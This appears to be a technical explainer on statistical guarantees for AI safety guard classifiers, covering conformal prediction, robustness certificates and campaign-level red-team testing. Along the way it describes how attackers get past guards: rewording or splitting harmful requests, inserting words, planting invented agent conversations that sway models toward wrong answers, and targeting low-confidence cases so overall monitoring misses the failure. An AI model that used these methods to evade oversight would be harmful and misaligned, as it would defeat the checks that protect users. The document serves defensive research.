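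The original guarantee assumed exact averages, but a program can only estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Yan and colleagues fixed this problem in 2023, but their method often returned every possible label. A guard with the same flaw would flag everything, including safe content.

Later work has mostly tried to make these methods less conservative or cheaper. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces the number of robustness calculations to one, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. A single noisy copy requires a stricter target,

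$$\alpha' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\right)$$

where r is the largest permitted change and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the company also screens images and has 500 harmful ones for calibration. With a 2% limit and r equal to half of σ, the target falls to 0.53%, so λ is the second lowest noisy score instead of the tenth. With r equal to σ, the target is 0.11%, which 500 images cannot support.

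Another approach is to calibrate on attacked examples. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calibrating at a suitable attack strength kept the error rate close to its target over a range of test-time attack strengths. The company would have to guess that range in advance.

An attacker who controls only part of the input is easier to defend against. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies network monitoring, where attackers can't change some features of the traffic. If no change the attacker can make alters the score, the original guarantee holds exactly. A chatbot user writes the whole prompt, so a text guard has little input that the user can't alter.

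### Why rewording is not a small change

A small change to an image is one that moves the pixel values by a small total distance, while for text, researchers usually measure the size of a change by counting edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) provides certificates for text classifiers, which are proofs that the classifier's answer stays the same whichever words an attacker adds, deletes or substitutes, up to a set number.

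Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used conformal risk control to replace robustness certificates with a test that needs less computation. Certificates based on smoothing can require about 2,000 runs of the classifier per input, while the test requires only one run beyond those that produce the label. The test approves an input if the classifier is confident enough about a noisy copy of it. They calibrate the test so that, on average, an attacker changes the label and still gets approval for at most 5% of inputs.

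In one experiment, a language model sorted news articles into four topics, and the attacker could insert up to five tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Tokens inserted | Certified by the full method | Approved by the cheaper test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Someone who puts a harmful request inside a story, translates it or spreads it over several messages changes far more than five tokens, though the meaning may stay the same. Inserting only the word "not" can turn a harmful instruction into a safety warning. A limit on edits therefore permits some changes in meaning and excludes most rewordings.

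Lists of synonyms don't solve the problem either. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) lets the attacker replace each word with one of up to eight similar words. A 20-word sentence could then have about 10¹⁹ versions, but they all have the same length and word order, so a person could easily write a paraphrase that is not among them.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses scores designed to change less when someone rewords a question. On seven question-answering benchmarks, these scores made predictions more stable under rewording. But the formal guarantee still assumes exchangeability, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

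This work is also hard to apply to guards because Zargarbashi and colleagues require the unaltered input to be exchangeable with the calibration set and assume that the attacker does not control where that input comes from. This fits a photograph that someone else took and the attacker altered slightly. But a jailbreaker usually writes the whole request and can start from one that already scores close to the threshold. For a guard, the guarantee would cover an attacker who receives a random harmful prompt and may change only a few words.

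### Proofs about a guard's internal representations

Since edits are a poor measure of meaning, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove properties of a guard's internal representations instead. A language-model classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers x, and its last layer converts them into a harm score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

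The weights wᵢ and the constant b come from training. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the representations of known harmful prompts, then asked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible value of z is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

Checking one corner of the box is therefore enough. For example, a box might have two coordinates, one ranging from 1 to 3 with a weight of 2 and the other from 0 to 4 with a weight of −1. If b is 0, the lowest z is 2 − 4 = −2. The harm score there is 0.12, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag every point in the box.

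They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew either one box or several smaller ones around 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated toxic statements. For every classifier, the boxes contained points that the classifier did not flag.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds. A single box around all the texts must contain the ones the classifier missed, so it was certain to fail. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have shown the same problem.

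Kezins and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the representations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. They used two thresholds, one that balanced the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful test texts.

| Classifier | Test texts caught, balanced threshold | Fitted distribution flagged, balanced threshold | Fitted distribution flagged, low threshold |
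|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% | 80% |

For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. The share of the fitted distribution that a classifier flagged poorly predicted how many real texts it caught, probably because the fitted distributions didn't match the representations well. Llama's fit ignored correlations between coordinates because 10,000 texts were too few to estimate them.

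Neither a failed proof nor a successful one would settle what happens with text. If the proof fails, there may be no text that produces the unflagged point, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a point back into a prompt. If it succeeds, the guarantee would cover only text whose representation falls inside the box. For Llama, a single box contained 23% of held-out harmful texts. An attacker who rewords a request may move its representation outside the box, and a proof about the last layer does not limit where the earlier layers put it.

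### Attacks on the surrounding text

An attacker can also leave a question or request unchanged and alter the text around it. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied this with language models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated answer sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time when a model answered alone. Then they showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

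Across four open models, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. The share did not fall when the invented models disagreed with each other or gave the right answer. In a more targeted attack, Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the tenth of questions on which it was least confident. The share fell from 92% to 52% on those questions but only from 90% to 86% across all questions, so an operator watching the overall rate might not notice. The attacker didn't need to know the right answers to choose these questions.

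Weighting the calibration examples cannot fix this, because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. The operator could treat the invented conversation as part of the input, but the attacker can change the conversation whenever the operator estimates new weights.

Recalibrating on answers given under this pressure brought the share back to 90%, but the sets grew from an average of 2.4 answers to 3.1 out of four. A system that acts on its own only when one answer remains did so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models worked alone. Hu and Su suggest calibrating on a mixture of invented conversations but have not tested this.

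They did not study guard models, but a guard that reads earlier messages, retrieved documents or notes from other agents may be open to the same kind of attack, because a user or outsider can write much of that text. A calibration set that contains only ordinary examples of such text would not reveal the vulnerability.

### Users who respond to the threshold

Some people adapt without looking for a jailbreak. They change their wording just enough to get past a refusal, as loan applicants may adjust their finances to meet a bank's rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a method for this case in *Performative Risk Control*. They assume that behaviour depends on the current threshold and changes only gradually as the threshold moves.

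In terms of a guard, the company starts at a threshold that flags everything and raises it in steps. At each step, it collects fresh examples under the current threshold, λ₀, and moves to the highest λ for which

$$\hat R(\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda - \lambda_0) \le \alpha$$

Here R̂(λ) is the missed-harm rate the new threshold would have had on those examples, and c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for users' reactions, where τ is an upper bound on how much their behaviour alone can change the missed-harm rate per unit change in the threshold.

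Suppose the current threshold is 0.30, the limit is 5%, c is one percentage point and τ is 0.5. If a threshold of 0.34 would have missed 2% of the harmful examples, the total is 2% + 1% + (0.5 × 0.04) = 5%, which exactly meets the limit. The company can move to 0.34, collect new examples and repeat the calculation, stopping when the steps become very small. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every threshold used along the way stays within the limit.

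The experiment tested the method on a credit dataset with simulated reactions from applicants, who could lower their predicted risk of default by up to 0.3 if this would get them approved without review. The limit on missed defaults was 30%, and each step used 2,000 applicants. The final error stayed within the limit when τ was large enough for the theorem to apply, and for some smaller values too.

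The company would have to choose τ without knowing how users will react. For ordinary users, it might estimate a reasonable value by trying several thresholds. Jailbreakers are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, because a tiny increase in λ could let through one prompt that thousands of people then copy. They also keep learning while the threshold stays the same, but the method assumes behaviour changes only when the threshold does.

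### A certificate over whole campaigns

The company can let attackers adapt during the test, and count whole campaigns instead of individual attempts:

1. Freeze the guard, its threshold and the main model.
2. Define a pool of attackers, a budget such as 100 attempts in one week, and what counts as success.
3. Draw attackers at random and have each run a full campaign without sharing results with the others.
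4. Count the campaigns that produced at least one success.

Within a campaign, attackers can use every refusal to improve the next attempt. The calculation needs only the campaigns to be independent of each other. If all 59 of 59 campaigns fail, the company can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such campaigns would succeed, because a true success rate of 5% would produce 59 failures only 4.8% of the time. Allowing some successes requires more campaigns:

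| Successful campaigns | Campaigns needed for a 5% limit | Campaigns needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company can't use recordings of these campaigns to choose a different threshold, because under that threshold the attackers would have seen different refusals and made different attempts. It can compare several thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, using new attackers for each.

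The result applies only to the pool of attackers and the attempt budget used in the test. If a second 100 attempts were like a fresh campaign, a 5% success rate would rise to 9.8%, but the true rate could be much higher because attackers would use what they had learned from the first 100. As with calibration data, ten people who run six campaigns each do not provide 60 independent campaigns. A limit based on language-model attackers also does not cover human experts.

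Attackers can also weaken the guarantee by sharing what they find. If each campaign has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed. If the successful attacker publishes the prompt, others can copy it, and the 5% limit no longer applies to them. The company would then have to block the published attack and run new campaigns against the updated guard, with attackers who know about the old attack.
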